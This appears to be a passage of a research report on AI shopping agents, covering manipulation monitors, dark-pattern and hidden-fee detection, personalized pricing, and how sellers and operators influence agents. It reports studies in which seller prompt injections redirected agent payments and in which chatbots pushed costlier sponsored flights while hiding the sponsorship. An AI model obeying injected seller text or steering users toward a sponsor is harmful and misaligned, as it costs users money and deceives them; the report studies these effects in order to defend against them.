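In early interviews, 12 people tried a version of Smith and colleagues' DISARM with a detailed panel that stayed on screen, and they rarely used it. Some thought repeated warnings would become a burden. The final version therefore interrupts the user only once and leaves the rest for them to open when they want. All three studies lasted a single session, so none shows whether people would still respond after a month of warnings.

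A good monitor could make users feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative AI that they should leave, a problem Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". They propose that interfaces also make it easy to switch to another AI, ask a person or stop. An advocate could go further and offer to make the purchase from another seller on the user's behalf.

### Whether to trust the monitor

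People seem ready to trust a monitor. Participants in the warden study rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for reliability, although few knew similar systems well. But the warden had steered some people away from the best investment, and they had no easy way to tell its good notes from its bad ones.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a monitor as a second layer of persuasion on top of the chatbot's. In their study, the monitor changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and a company could use that power to serve its own commercial interests. For instance, a monitor from a company that owns a hotel-booking site could warn users only about recommendations for hotels on other sites. The researchers want independent auditors to examine monitors as well as the chatbots they watch.

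A monitor must also read every message, including what users tell a chatbot about their health or money. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected these conversations could learn which users are easiest to steer. In the AI Watchdog study, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered suggestions and reported less awareness of manipulation.

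Running the monitor on the user's own device would keep the conversations private, but in the AI Watchdog experiment the detector ran on the researchers' server because the model, Llama 3.3 70B, was too demanding for many participants' computers. It was the best of the nine open models the researchers tried, whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 92%. The warden simulations are more encouraging, because one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone was Gemma 3 4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

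## Detecting dark patterns, hidden fees and personalized prices

A monitor that reads only the chat will miss what the seller does elsewhere. An advocate needs to see the page to catch an insurance box ticked in advance, and it needs a record of the whole purchase to catch a fee added at the last step of checkout. It also needs the prices other people see to tell whether its user was quoted a higher one, and the text of the contract to find a renewal clause deep in the terms.

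Researchers usually score detectors on precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds. If a site has 16 dark patterns and a detector issues 10 warnings, 8 of them correct, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here.

### Dark patterns on pages

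A detector can analyse a page's code or a screenshot of the page. The code contains the exact text, and software can edit the code to remove a trick. But the code of real sites varies from visit to visit and can be too long for a language model to process. Most recent detectors use screenshots because they show what the customer sees, including colours and sizes.

UIGuard, the system in *Unveiling the Tricks* (2023), checks screenshots of Android apps for dark patterns. It locates buttons and text, recognizes icons, identifies which boxes are ticked, and compares the colours of neighbouring buttons. It then applies hand-written rules to detect known tricks, such as a prominent "Install" button beside a faint "No Thanks." The full system had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.49 for a version that used only the text.

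In its developers' test, UIGuard flagged 82.2% of 1,353 screens that contained a dark pattern and 3.8% of 4,999 screens that did not. About 85% of the screens it flagged therefore contained one. *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later tested UIGuard on its own collection of screenshots, and UIGuard did much worse. Recall was 71% and precision only 33%, so two out of three warnings were false.

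Shi and colleagues built a competing tool, DPGuard. An image classifier first checks whether a screenshot contains any dark pattern, and if it does, OpenAI's GPT-4o identifies the type. This saves money, but GPT-4o is not run on screens that the classifier wrongly clears. DPGuard's overall precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.69. These averages include clean screens that it correctly labeled as clean, which are the easiest cases. Its F1 score was 0.73 on mobile apps and 0.50 on websites.

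*Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most accurate results. Its system, AutoBot, converts a screenshot into a table of each element's text, type, position, font size and colours. A language model then labels each row. The researchers tried three models on 1,152 websites.

| Language model in AutoBot | Where it runs | Precision | Recall |
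|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's servers | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | User's computer | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5 | User's computer | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The smallest model, Flan-T5, keeps screenshots private and took less than half a second on a 2023 laptop with a graphics processor, but more than a quarter of its warnings were wrong. Nayak and colleagues argue that users can safely ignore a false warning. That may be true of a single false warning but not of many, as is also the case with chat monitors.

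Nayak and colleagues also ran DPGuard on their websites. Its F1 scores for seven types of dark pattern ranged from 0 to 0.55. Both UIGuard and DPGuard did worse in a rival team's test than in their own developers' test, and none of the studies discussed here includes such a test of AutoBot. An advocate's developer should expect a detector to be less accurate on unfamiliar sites than its first paper reports.

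Part of the difference comes from definitions. UIGuard's developers counted an advert as disguised only if it appeared in the middle of the screen and looked like normal content. Shi and colleagues also counted banners at the top and bottom. A detector can therefore describe a page correctly and still be marked wrong under one of the two definitions.

Detectors do best when the task is narrow. *DarkDialogs* (Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods, 2023) looked for only ten dark patterns in cookie notices and reported 99% accuracy in classifying them. Accuracy also counts patterns correctly reported as absent, so it can be higher than precision or recall. DarkDialogs collected 2,417 notices from 10,992 websites and found 3,744 dark patterns in them, about 1.5 per notice.

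### Detectors that move through a site

A single screenshot cannot show that a site makes cancellation difficult or quietly adds a magazine subscription to the basket. AutoBot leaves out all patterns that depend on time or on what the user does. An advocate that carries out tasks on a site could look for these patterns as it works.

*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes an agent that uses two models. One operates the website, and a copy of each screenshot it takes goes to the other, which looks for dark patterns related to privacy. This separation lets the second model keep checking for dark patterns while the first works on the task.

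An agent can navigate a site and still miss dark patterns. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) compared an agent's findings with 100 examples that had known answers. For patterns that add steps to a process, precision was 95.2% and recall 90.9%. For hidden information, precision was 80.5% but recall only 40.5%, meaning the agent was usually right when it reported a case but missed most of them. An advocate with recall this low should not tell its user that a site is free of hidden terms.

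The agent may also lose track of a pattern it has already found. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which studies how dark patterns mislead agents, tested language models as separate detectors. They identified a dark pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks that had one, but their accuracy at each step ranged from 32% to 71%, depending on the model. An advocate could reduce these lapses by keeping a list of the patterns it has found and checking it before it pays.

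### What happens to users' choices

Detection helps only if the user or the advocate then acts differently. UIGuard's developers asked 58 people to find malicious designs in app screens. At first, participants found 18.5% of the dark patterns. After seeing UIGuard's results for those screens, they found 57.8% of the dark patterns in new screens with similar tricks.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Participants also knew to look for tricks, unlike most shoppers. And they trusted the tool too much. When UIGuard wrongly flagged a harmless design, participants accepted the false alarm in 83% of their explanations and blamed themselves for missing the supposed trick.

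Nayak and colleagues had 151 people use two specially made websites, one with dark patterns highlighted and one without. The highlights did not make the site measurably harder to use, and 38% of participants said the highlights encouraged them to change their choice. The researchers did not measure what people chose. This matters because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found, in a study of chatbots, that people who notice a trick don't always resist it.

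A more direct approach is to change the page. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*From Awareness to Action*, 2023) tested a browser extension called Dark Pita that lets people hide disguised adverts, turn off autoplay, or restore the dislike counts that YouTube removed. Fifteen people used it for two weeks and switched on changes 280 times. Those changes took effect 14,355 times as people browsed.

This approach also takes a lot of work. For Dark Pita, the researchers made 31 changes by hand for five websites, and two stopped working when Amazon and Netflix updated their pages. Newer language models might write such changes automatically, but the models would have to avoid hiding information the user needs. The study did not measure whether people spent less money or time.

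Participants wanted different things from the tool. Several liked autoplay on YouTube's homepage because the previews helped them choose a video, but turned it off on the pages where they watched one. An advocate would therefore need to check its user's preferences before removing a feature that a detector flags as a dark pattern.

An advocate could also pause before a risky action. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. An advocate could untick an insurance box without asking, and pause the purchase only when it doesn't know whether the user wants the cover.

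### Hidden fees

Hidden fees are hard to detect from a screenshot because the evidence is often on a later page. DPGuard's F1 score for hidden costs was 0.27 on mobile apps and 0.25 on websites. AutoBot's was 0.83 with Gemini, 0.29 with Qwen and 0.21 with Flan-T5. Its test set contained only 28 hidden costs, so a few different answers would change these scores considerably.

An advocate can get better evidence by following the purchase to the last page before payment. It records the advertised price, enters the delivery address, declines optional extras, and compares the final total with the first price. If a ticket is listed at $89 and the checkout adds $24 in fees, the buyer pays $113, which is 27% more than the listed price.

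The comparison matters most when the advocate chooses between sellers. If another seller lists the same ticket at $99 and adds $5, its total is $104. Sorting by listed price would put the $89 ticket first, although it costs $9 more in total. The advocate should compare totals for the same ticket, delivery method and date, and show taxes separately from fees the seller chose to add.

This method needs little judgment about whether a design is deceptive, because it mostly involves subtracting one price from another. But many sites show the total only after the customer has logged in or entered an address, so the advocate must give personal details to sellers it will not buy from. A site may also hold a seat or a hotel room during checkout, so an advocate that checks 30 sellers could keep other customers from buying. The advocate must also stop before pressing the button that completes the purchase,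 and some sites label that button misleadingly.

The final total can still leave out later charges. Shi and colleagues say an app has a hidden cost if it offers a free trial without stating the price after the trial. If a service is free for one month and then costs $15 a month, the checkout total is $0, but a customer who forgets to cancel pays $165 in the first year. The advocate would have to find the renewal price in the terms and calculate the total cost over the time the user expects to keep the service.

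### Personalized prices

A customer who sees a price of $42.10 can't tell whether someone else sees $40. The advocate has the same problem because it sees only its own user's price. To detect personalized prices, somebody has to request the same item through different profiles.

The requests should be simultaneous, since a shop may change its prices every few minutes, and should use the same store, delivery address and quantity. Prices may still differ for reasons unrelated to the profiles, such as a delay in updating one of the shop's servers. The test therefore needs control pairs, in which two accounts with identical profiles make the same request. The price differences within these pairs show how much prices vary without personalization.

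Suppose one account has bought expensive kitchen equipment and another has bought only discounted goods. Both request a price for the same coffee maker at the same moment, and the first account's price is $2.10 higher. In 20 control pairs, the prices differ by no more than $0.40.

If purchase history had no effect, each of the 21 pairs would be equally likely to show the largest difference, so the chance of it being the test pair would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. The result is therefore good reason to suspect that the profiles matter, but one test pair is not enough to be confident.

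The tester should repeat the comparison with a new pair of accounts each time. If purchase history had no effect and both accounts in each pair were equally likely to get the higher price, the chance that the account with expensive purchases would get the higher price in all ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. Using the same two accounts ten times would be much weaker evidence, because a shop that tests prices may assign each account to a price group at random and leave it there. Those two accounts would then differ by $2.10 every time, even if the shop ignored their histories.

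Control pairs can reveal such an experiment, but they may miss a small one. If the shop charges the higher price to a random 2% of accounts, the two accounts will see different prices in about 4% of control pairs. A test with 20 control pairs then has about a 45% chance of finding no difference.

Even a clear result would prove only that the two kinds of profile get different prices under the conditions of the test. It would not show which part of the profile the shop used, unless the tester changed one detail at a time. It also would not show that the shop had estimated anyone's willingness to pay, since the shop might offer a discount to every new customer. Finally, it would not show whether the retailer or a delivery platform set the price, or whether the advocate's own user pays more than average.

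### What many users can detect together

An advocate working for one person would struggle to run these tests because its user has only one purchase history. Invented accounts have no real history for a shop to respond to, and they may break the shop's rules. A service that runs advocates for many people could compare the prices that real customers see for the same item at the same time.

Pooling also makes small differences visible. Suppose that prices for an item vary by a standard deviation of $1 for reasons unrelated to the customer, and that frequent customers pay $0.50 more on average. With n customers in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is:

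Standard error = $1 × √(2/n)

With 10 customers in each group, the standard error is $0.45, so a difference of $0.50 could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the standard error falls to $0.10, a fifth of that difference.

Real customers differ in many ways at once, which makes the cause of a price difference harder to identify. For example, frequent customers might live in cities where the shop's prices are higher for everyone. The service could reduce this problem by asking users in the same area to request a price at the same second. It would need data about its users to group them, so it would hold a valuable record of what each of them buys and pays.

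Consumer Reports, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the media organization More Perfect Union jointly investigated pricing experiments at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, and published a report in late 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents…”* (2026) credits the report with forcing Instacart to drop the practice after a public backlash. Groundwork Collaborative helped produce the report and campaigns against such pricing, so it is not a neutral judge of the report's influence.

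A price experiment also differs from personalized pricing. If a company assigns prices at random, two customers can pay different amounts for the same eggs without the company using any data about them. A paired test would then show price differences between identical profiles as well as between different ones. The customer who pays more still loses money, so an advocate could tell its user that others were getting a lower price, but it should not claim that the company had singled the user out.

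### Laws that require disclosure

A company knows whether it used personal data to set a price, so requiring it to disclose this could replace some of the work of detecting personalized prices. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in 2025, requires covered businesses to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

According to Groundwork Collaborative, legislators in 24 states introduced at least 40 bills on personalized algorithmic pricing in the first half of 2026. Some of these bills may never pass, and a state could restrict the practice itself instead of following New York's approach.

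A notice is a useful signal for an advocate and is easy to read automatically. An advocate that sees one could check rival sellers, look at the price without logging in, or ask a pooled service what others are paying. But New York's notice doesn't state what the price would have been without the personal data, or whether the data raised or lowered it, so a customer who gets a loyalty discount could see the same words as one who pays extra.

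If most large shops displayed the notice on most products, it would also stop helping the advocate choose between shops. Requiring shops to show a reference price, such as the price for a customer they know nothing about, would be more informative, because the advocate could calculate the difference between that and the user's price. However, a shop could respond by raising the reference price so that every personalized price looked like a discount.

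A missing notice is weak evidence that a shop charges everyone the same price. The law may not cover the shop, the shop may not be complying, or it may be varying prices at random without using personal data. It would still take paired tests to check whether companies that display no notice personalize their prices, and a regulator could use the results to decide which companies to investigate.

### Unfair contract terms

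Contracts are easier to obtain than other customers' prices, since companies usually publish their terms. CLAUDETTE, a research tool developed by European legal scholars and computer scientists, marks sentences in online terms of service that may be unfair to consumers, such as a clause that lets the company change the contract whenever it likes.

General language models let people ask more specific questions about a contract. Prakash (2024) proposes TermLens, a browser plugin that uses a language model to find financial obligations hidden in the fine print of a purchase. A case study shows that this is feasible, but one case cannot show how often the plugin would miss a term or raise a false alarm.

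As with chat monitors, false alarms could outnumber correct warnings. If 5 of a contract's 100 clauses are unfair, a checker that finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of the fair clauses will flag 4 unfair clauses and about 5 fair ones. The unfair clause it misses may be the most expensive.

Whether a term is unfair also depends partly on local law. A clause that requires private arbitration of disputes may be unenforceable in one country and routine in another, so a checker trained on European contracts could mislead an American customer. Some terms are unfair only in combination, such as automatic renewal and a rule that customers must cancel by post 30 days in advance. A tool that judges each sentence separately would miss this, particularly if the two rules are in different documents.

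An advocate has to find the terms before it can check them. Shi and colleagues treat important information behind a link as a form of hidden information, a broad type of dark pattern that the auditing agent missed in most cases. The advocate should therefore open every linked document before checkout and save a copy, since the company may change the page.

The advocate could then give its user a short list of the facts that affect the decision: the price after any trial, the renewal date, how to cancel, and what the company may change. Each item should quote the relevant clause so the user can check it. A list would be more useful than a single fairness score because people care about different terms. Someone who plans to cancel after a month needs to know the notice period, while someone who stores family photos with a service needs to know when it can delete them.

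Most companies will not rewrite their standard terms for one customer, so finding a bad clause rarely leads to a negotiation. The advocate can still recommend a seller with better terms, turn off automatic renewal or schedule the cancellation. For the customer with the free month, canceling on day 28 would avoid the $165, even if the renewal clause is legal.

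## How sellers influence the advocate's choices

An advocate compares products by reading titles, descriptions and messages that sellers wrote, so a seller can write them to influence the advocate rather than the user. The seller can use ordinary marketing, such as calling a product a best seller, or try prompt injection by hiding instructions in the text, as Inject+Voss did in the negotiation competition. The product's position on the page and the design of the site can also influence the advocate, though the platform often controls these.

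A salesperson has to persuade customers one at a time, but a sentence that sways an AI model may sway every advocate that runs on it. A seller can also test hundreds of versions of the sentence on the model in private before publishing one.

### The price of a marketing phrase

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an AI shopper would pay because of a single sentence. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a marketing sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's price equivalent:

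Price equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here g is the percentage price increase, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the sentence. Each product had the sentence in half of the trials and appeared first in half, so neither the product nor the order could explain the result. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Sentence added to the product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
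|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts on this kind of product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (other product: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | over 26% |
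| A neutral fact | 2.0% | 1.5% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 to the agent. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because high sales are some evidence of quality, although the agent could not check the claim. But GPT-4o would pay up to $29 more for a product when told "nine in ten buyers keep it" than when told "one in ten returns it", even though the two statements mean the same thing.

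At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product that was nearly out of stock 95% of the time and the one with the "nine in ten" wording 72% of the time. But a 1.6% price increase was enough to cancel the effect of low stock, while cancelling the effect of the wording took a 22.3% increase. Counting only how often the agent chose each product would have hidden this difference.

The price equivalent also depends on how sensitive an agent is to price. In the researchers' simplest model, it is the sentence's effect on the agent's choice divided by that sensitivity. If two agents find an expert's recommendation equally attractive but one is twice as sensitive to price, the recommendation's price equivalent is half as large for that agent. This helps explain why the recommendation was worth only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, even though Sonnet often chose the recommended product when prices were equal. Amazon's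 Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than double the price, but it also appears less sensitive to price, since it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%.

Buecheler and colleagues warn against relying on the exact percentages. When they reworded the task without changing its meaning, the percentages for strong sentences moved by up to about 8 percentage points. They also varied between products, from 10% to more than 26% for the claim about 10,000 customers. The broad ranking was more stable. Most of the models are also old now, and the agent had no information about what its user wanted.

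Sellers can already use such measurements. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences and retested the best one, which then had a price equivalent 13.3 points above the average of the nine. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one added 23.6 points.

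### How agents compare with people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both agents and people in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Each of 17 models opened two product pages and put the product it judged better in the basket. On some pages, the researchers had added a short message, or nudge, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. Thirty people each made 50 choices of the same kind. The table shows how many percentage points a nudge added to a product's chance of being chosen.

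| Who chose | Ordinary pairs of products | Pairs with the same rating and price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their results for nudges are more mixed. The people saw only ordinary pairs, and on those the nudges moved eight models more than they moved people and nine models less. The human figure is also uncertain because the sample was small.

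Nudges had much larger effects when the two products had the same rating and price. An agent that uses a best-seller claim to break such a tie may harm its user little, though it still gives the seller a sale. The ordinary pairs better test whether a nudge can outweigh a real difference between products.

Agents also reacted more strongly than people to ratings and prices. This is partly what a user would want, but customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality. With o4-mini, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 81.2 points. An agent that relies on ratings this heavily gives sellers a strong reason to buy fake reviews.

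The most effective nudge was a claim that the review site Wirecutter had named the product its top pick. An advocate could check this by visiting Wirecutter, but it has no easy way to check a shop's claim about its own sales.

### Position, badges and speed

Allouah and colleagues built an imitation shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and added badges at random. From the agents' choices they estimated a score U for each product, which gives the probability of choosing product j:

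P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

The sum covers all eight products. In the table, each product would have a 10% chance of selection without a badge.

| Agent's model | Chance with an "Overall Pick" badge | Chance with a "Sponsored" label | Price rise offset by moving to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% | about 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% | about 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% | 17% |

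In the same estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge raises a product's score by 1.060, and the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. A seller that gains the badge could therefore multiply its price by exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92 without losing sales. This 92% increase is far above the price equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues found, probably because their two products were nearly identical, which makes a price difference hard to overlook.

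A platform that awards badges and ranks products can therefore steer advocates without changing any product descriptions, and it can sell that influence. The "Sponsored" label makes agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but an advertiser usually pays for a better position too. Based on the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, a product with a 10% chance of being chosen would have about a 25% chance if it moved from the bottom row to the top and gained the label, with nothing else on the page changed.

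Models favoured different positions. GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The bias remained when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so the way a model reads images is not the only cause.

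More recent work suggests that changing an advocate's settings can reduce the problem. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found position effects mainly when models used little reasoning effort. Every model that had disadvantaged products in middle positions did so less when it used more effort.

Sellers can also gain by answering an advocate's enquiry quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents contacted the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Accepting the first offer does the user no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent cannot know whether they are unless it waits to compare them.

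In *Magentic Marketplace*, increasing the search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare (the value of what customers received minus what they paid), although Gal and Elkin-Koren had expected a wider choice to help. Welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. A seller might exploit this by listing the same product under several names to crowd out better products.

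### Dark patterns

Agents that operate websites also encounter dark patterns. *SusBench* (2025) added nine types of dark pattern to 55 real consumer websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Agents and people had trouble with the same three types: preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information. Both were better at resisting more obvious tricks. An advocate may therefore miss a preselected insurance option that its user would also have missed.

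*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents and found that most were more susceptible to dark patterns, and completed fewer tasks, when they received screenshots as well as the page's code. This is a problem for an advocate because most recent dark pattern detectors work from screenshots. The two-model design in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* could avoid the problem if only the detecting model received the screenshots.

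### Hidden instructions

Sellers can use marketing phrases to give an advocate a reason to choose a product, or prompt injection, which is text meant to replace the user's instructions. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives the user's request and the seller's text as one sequence of words, without a firm boundary between them.

*Magentic Marketplace* compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation: false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The two open models also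 paid that business more when it used false credentials or invented popularity.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current models would do. The results are more relevant to cheap advocates, which may run on small models for years.

GPT-4.1 largely resisted false signs of popularity here, but when Cherep and colleagues tested the same model, nudges raised a product's chance of selection by 30 points. The different tasks probably explain much of this gap. In the simulated market, the agent had a list of required dishes and amenities and was told to find the lowest price. In the shopping experiment, it only had to decide which product was better, so a seller's claims could influence it more.

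### Defenses

A stronger model appears to help most against prompt injection. It is a less reliable defense against marketing, since Claude Sonnet 4 was far more responsive to nudges than several smaller models. Newer models still overlook small differences between products. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, when one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

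Simple warnings give agents limited protection. Telling agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, and *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* found that increasingly specific warnings about dark patterns cut susceptibility by only about 32% on average. Telling the agent what its user wants worked better. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust experts' recommendations, the effect of nudges almost disappeared. Telling agents to prioritize price also weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge. The risk is that agents treat such statements as absolute. When told that the user values expert recommendations, they followed the nudge almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating.

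Another defense is to separate data from instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues use a filter that keeps only fixed fields from a seller's messages, which would remove most marketing phrases along with hidden instructions. Position and badges still influenced agents that received only structured data, so the filter would also have to drop the badges and shuffle the products. Shuffling alone stops a biased agent from favouring a particular seller, but an agent that always picks the first product would then be choosing at random.

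The advocate could avoid this by letting an ordinary program make the final comparison. The user might ask for the lowest total price among headphones with noise cancellation and a rating of at least 4.3. If two pairs qualify at $130 and $146, the program picks the cheaper one, whatever the other pair's seller has written. This rule works well only if the program has good data. In *Magentic Marketplace*, choosing the cheapest restaurant without knowing its amenities produced worse results than most of the commercial models did. One sensible approach is to have the language model collect the facts and the program compare the offers.

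Neither can tell whether the facts are true. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and only sellers knew a product's quality before the sale. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product but $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and succeeded.

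If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a dishonest seller with a deposit expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p is above 25%. With deposits available, sales of misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per simulation, and both buyers and honest trade did better. Deposits made little difference to deception when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. The scheme also depends on buyers being able to verify quality easily after delivery, which is harder for a mattress's durability than for a cable's length.

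The last defense is to ask the user before paying. *Magentic Marketplace* recommends that people keep control of important purchases, but it did not test this. Confirmation should catch obvious errors, such as a payment to the wrong business or an unwanted insurance policy. It is less likely to catch the influence of marketing, because a user who sees only "best-selling headphones, $146" has no reason to object. The advocate should also show the $130 pair and explain that, apart from price, the only difference it found was the seller's claim about sales.

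## Conflicts of interest and the duty of loyalty

A seller has to influence an advocate from outside, through product descriptions, badges and hidden instructions. The company that operates the advocate writes the advocate's instructions, so it can tell it which products to favour. Its incentive to do so depends largely on who pays it.

### Who pays the operator

Suppose an advocate finds two pairs of headphones that suit its user equally well, one for $130 and one for $146. The table shows what the operator would earn from each sale under five invented arrangements.

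| Source of the operator's income | Earned on the $130 pair | Earned on the $146 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription from the user | $0 | $0 |
| Advertiser that pays $5 per sale of the $146 pair | $0 | $5.00 |
| Commission of 5% from either shop | $6.50 | $7.30 |
| Own brand, where the operator makes the $146 pair | $0 | $40.00 |
| Donations and grants | $0 | $0 |

A user who buys the more expensive pair loses $16 under every arrangement. An operator that makes the $146 pair gains $40 from that choice, which gives it by far the strongest reason to recommend that pair. With equal commissions, the operator earns only 80 cents more from the expensive pair, but it would earn $14.60 more if the shop selling that pair paid 10% and the other shop paid nothing. Percentage commissions also discourage hard bargaining, because an advocate that talked a seller down from $146 to $130 would cost its operator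 80 cents.

An operator that relies on subscriptions earns the same whatever the user buys. But it still saves money on computing if the advocate compares three shops instead of thirty, and it gains from making the service hard to leave.

Companies can also combine subscriptions with advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a better free plan lowers what people will pay to avoid adverts. A company that does this may therefore have a reason to keep its free advice worse than it could be.

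Advertising has already reached AI products. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives Amazon as an example of a conflict of interest over own-brand sales. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, launched in 2025, buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In 2026 Amazon made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on the user's shopping history. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertisers influence the results.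 The brief shows that Amazon could profit from steering users, but offers no evidence that Amazon steers them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders who would profit from steering users, but it depends on its donors and may hesitate to offend them. It may also only be able to afford a weaker model. In Project Deal, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice.

### What models do for a sponsor

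In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from some airlines. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model recommended one of two flights. In the version that Maier and colleagues later repeated, the two flights had comparable schedules, but the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700.

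Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for well-off users rose by 17.5 percentage points.

To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn. They then fitted a formula to the models' choices:

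P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The model's initial leaning toward the sponsor is α, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the user's and the company's interests. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the user's term is −0.7β for someone with $1,000 and −0.007β for someone with $100,000. A model that follows this formula will recommend the expensive flight more readily to rich users. Most models started with a moderate or strong leaning toward the sponsor, and they responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. But even a rich user gains nothing by paying $700 extra for a comparable flight. An advocate that knows its user is rich could harm them by acting on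 that knowledge, even if it never reveals it to a seller.

Some models recommended the sponsored flight when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one. The average rate in such cases was still 21.4%.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in more than 80% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time.

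### Asking for better advice

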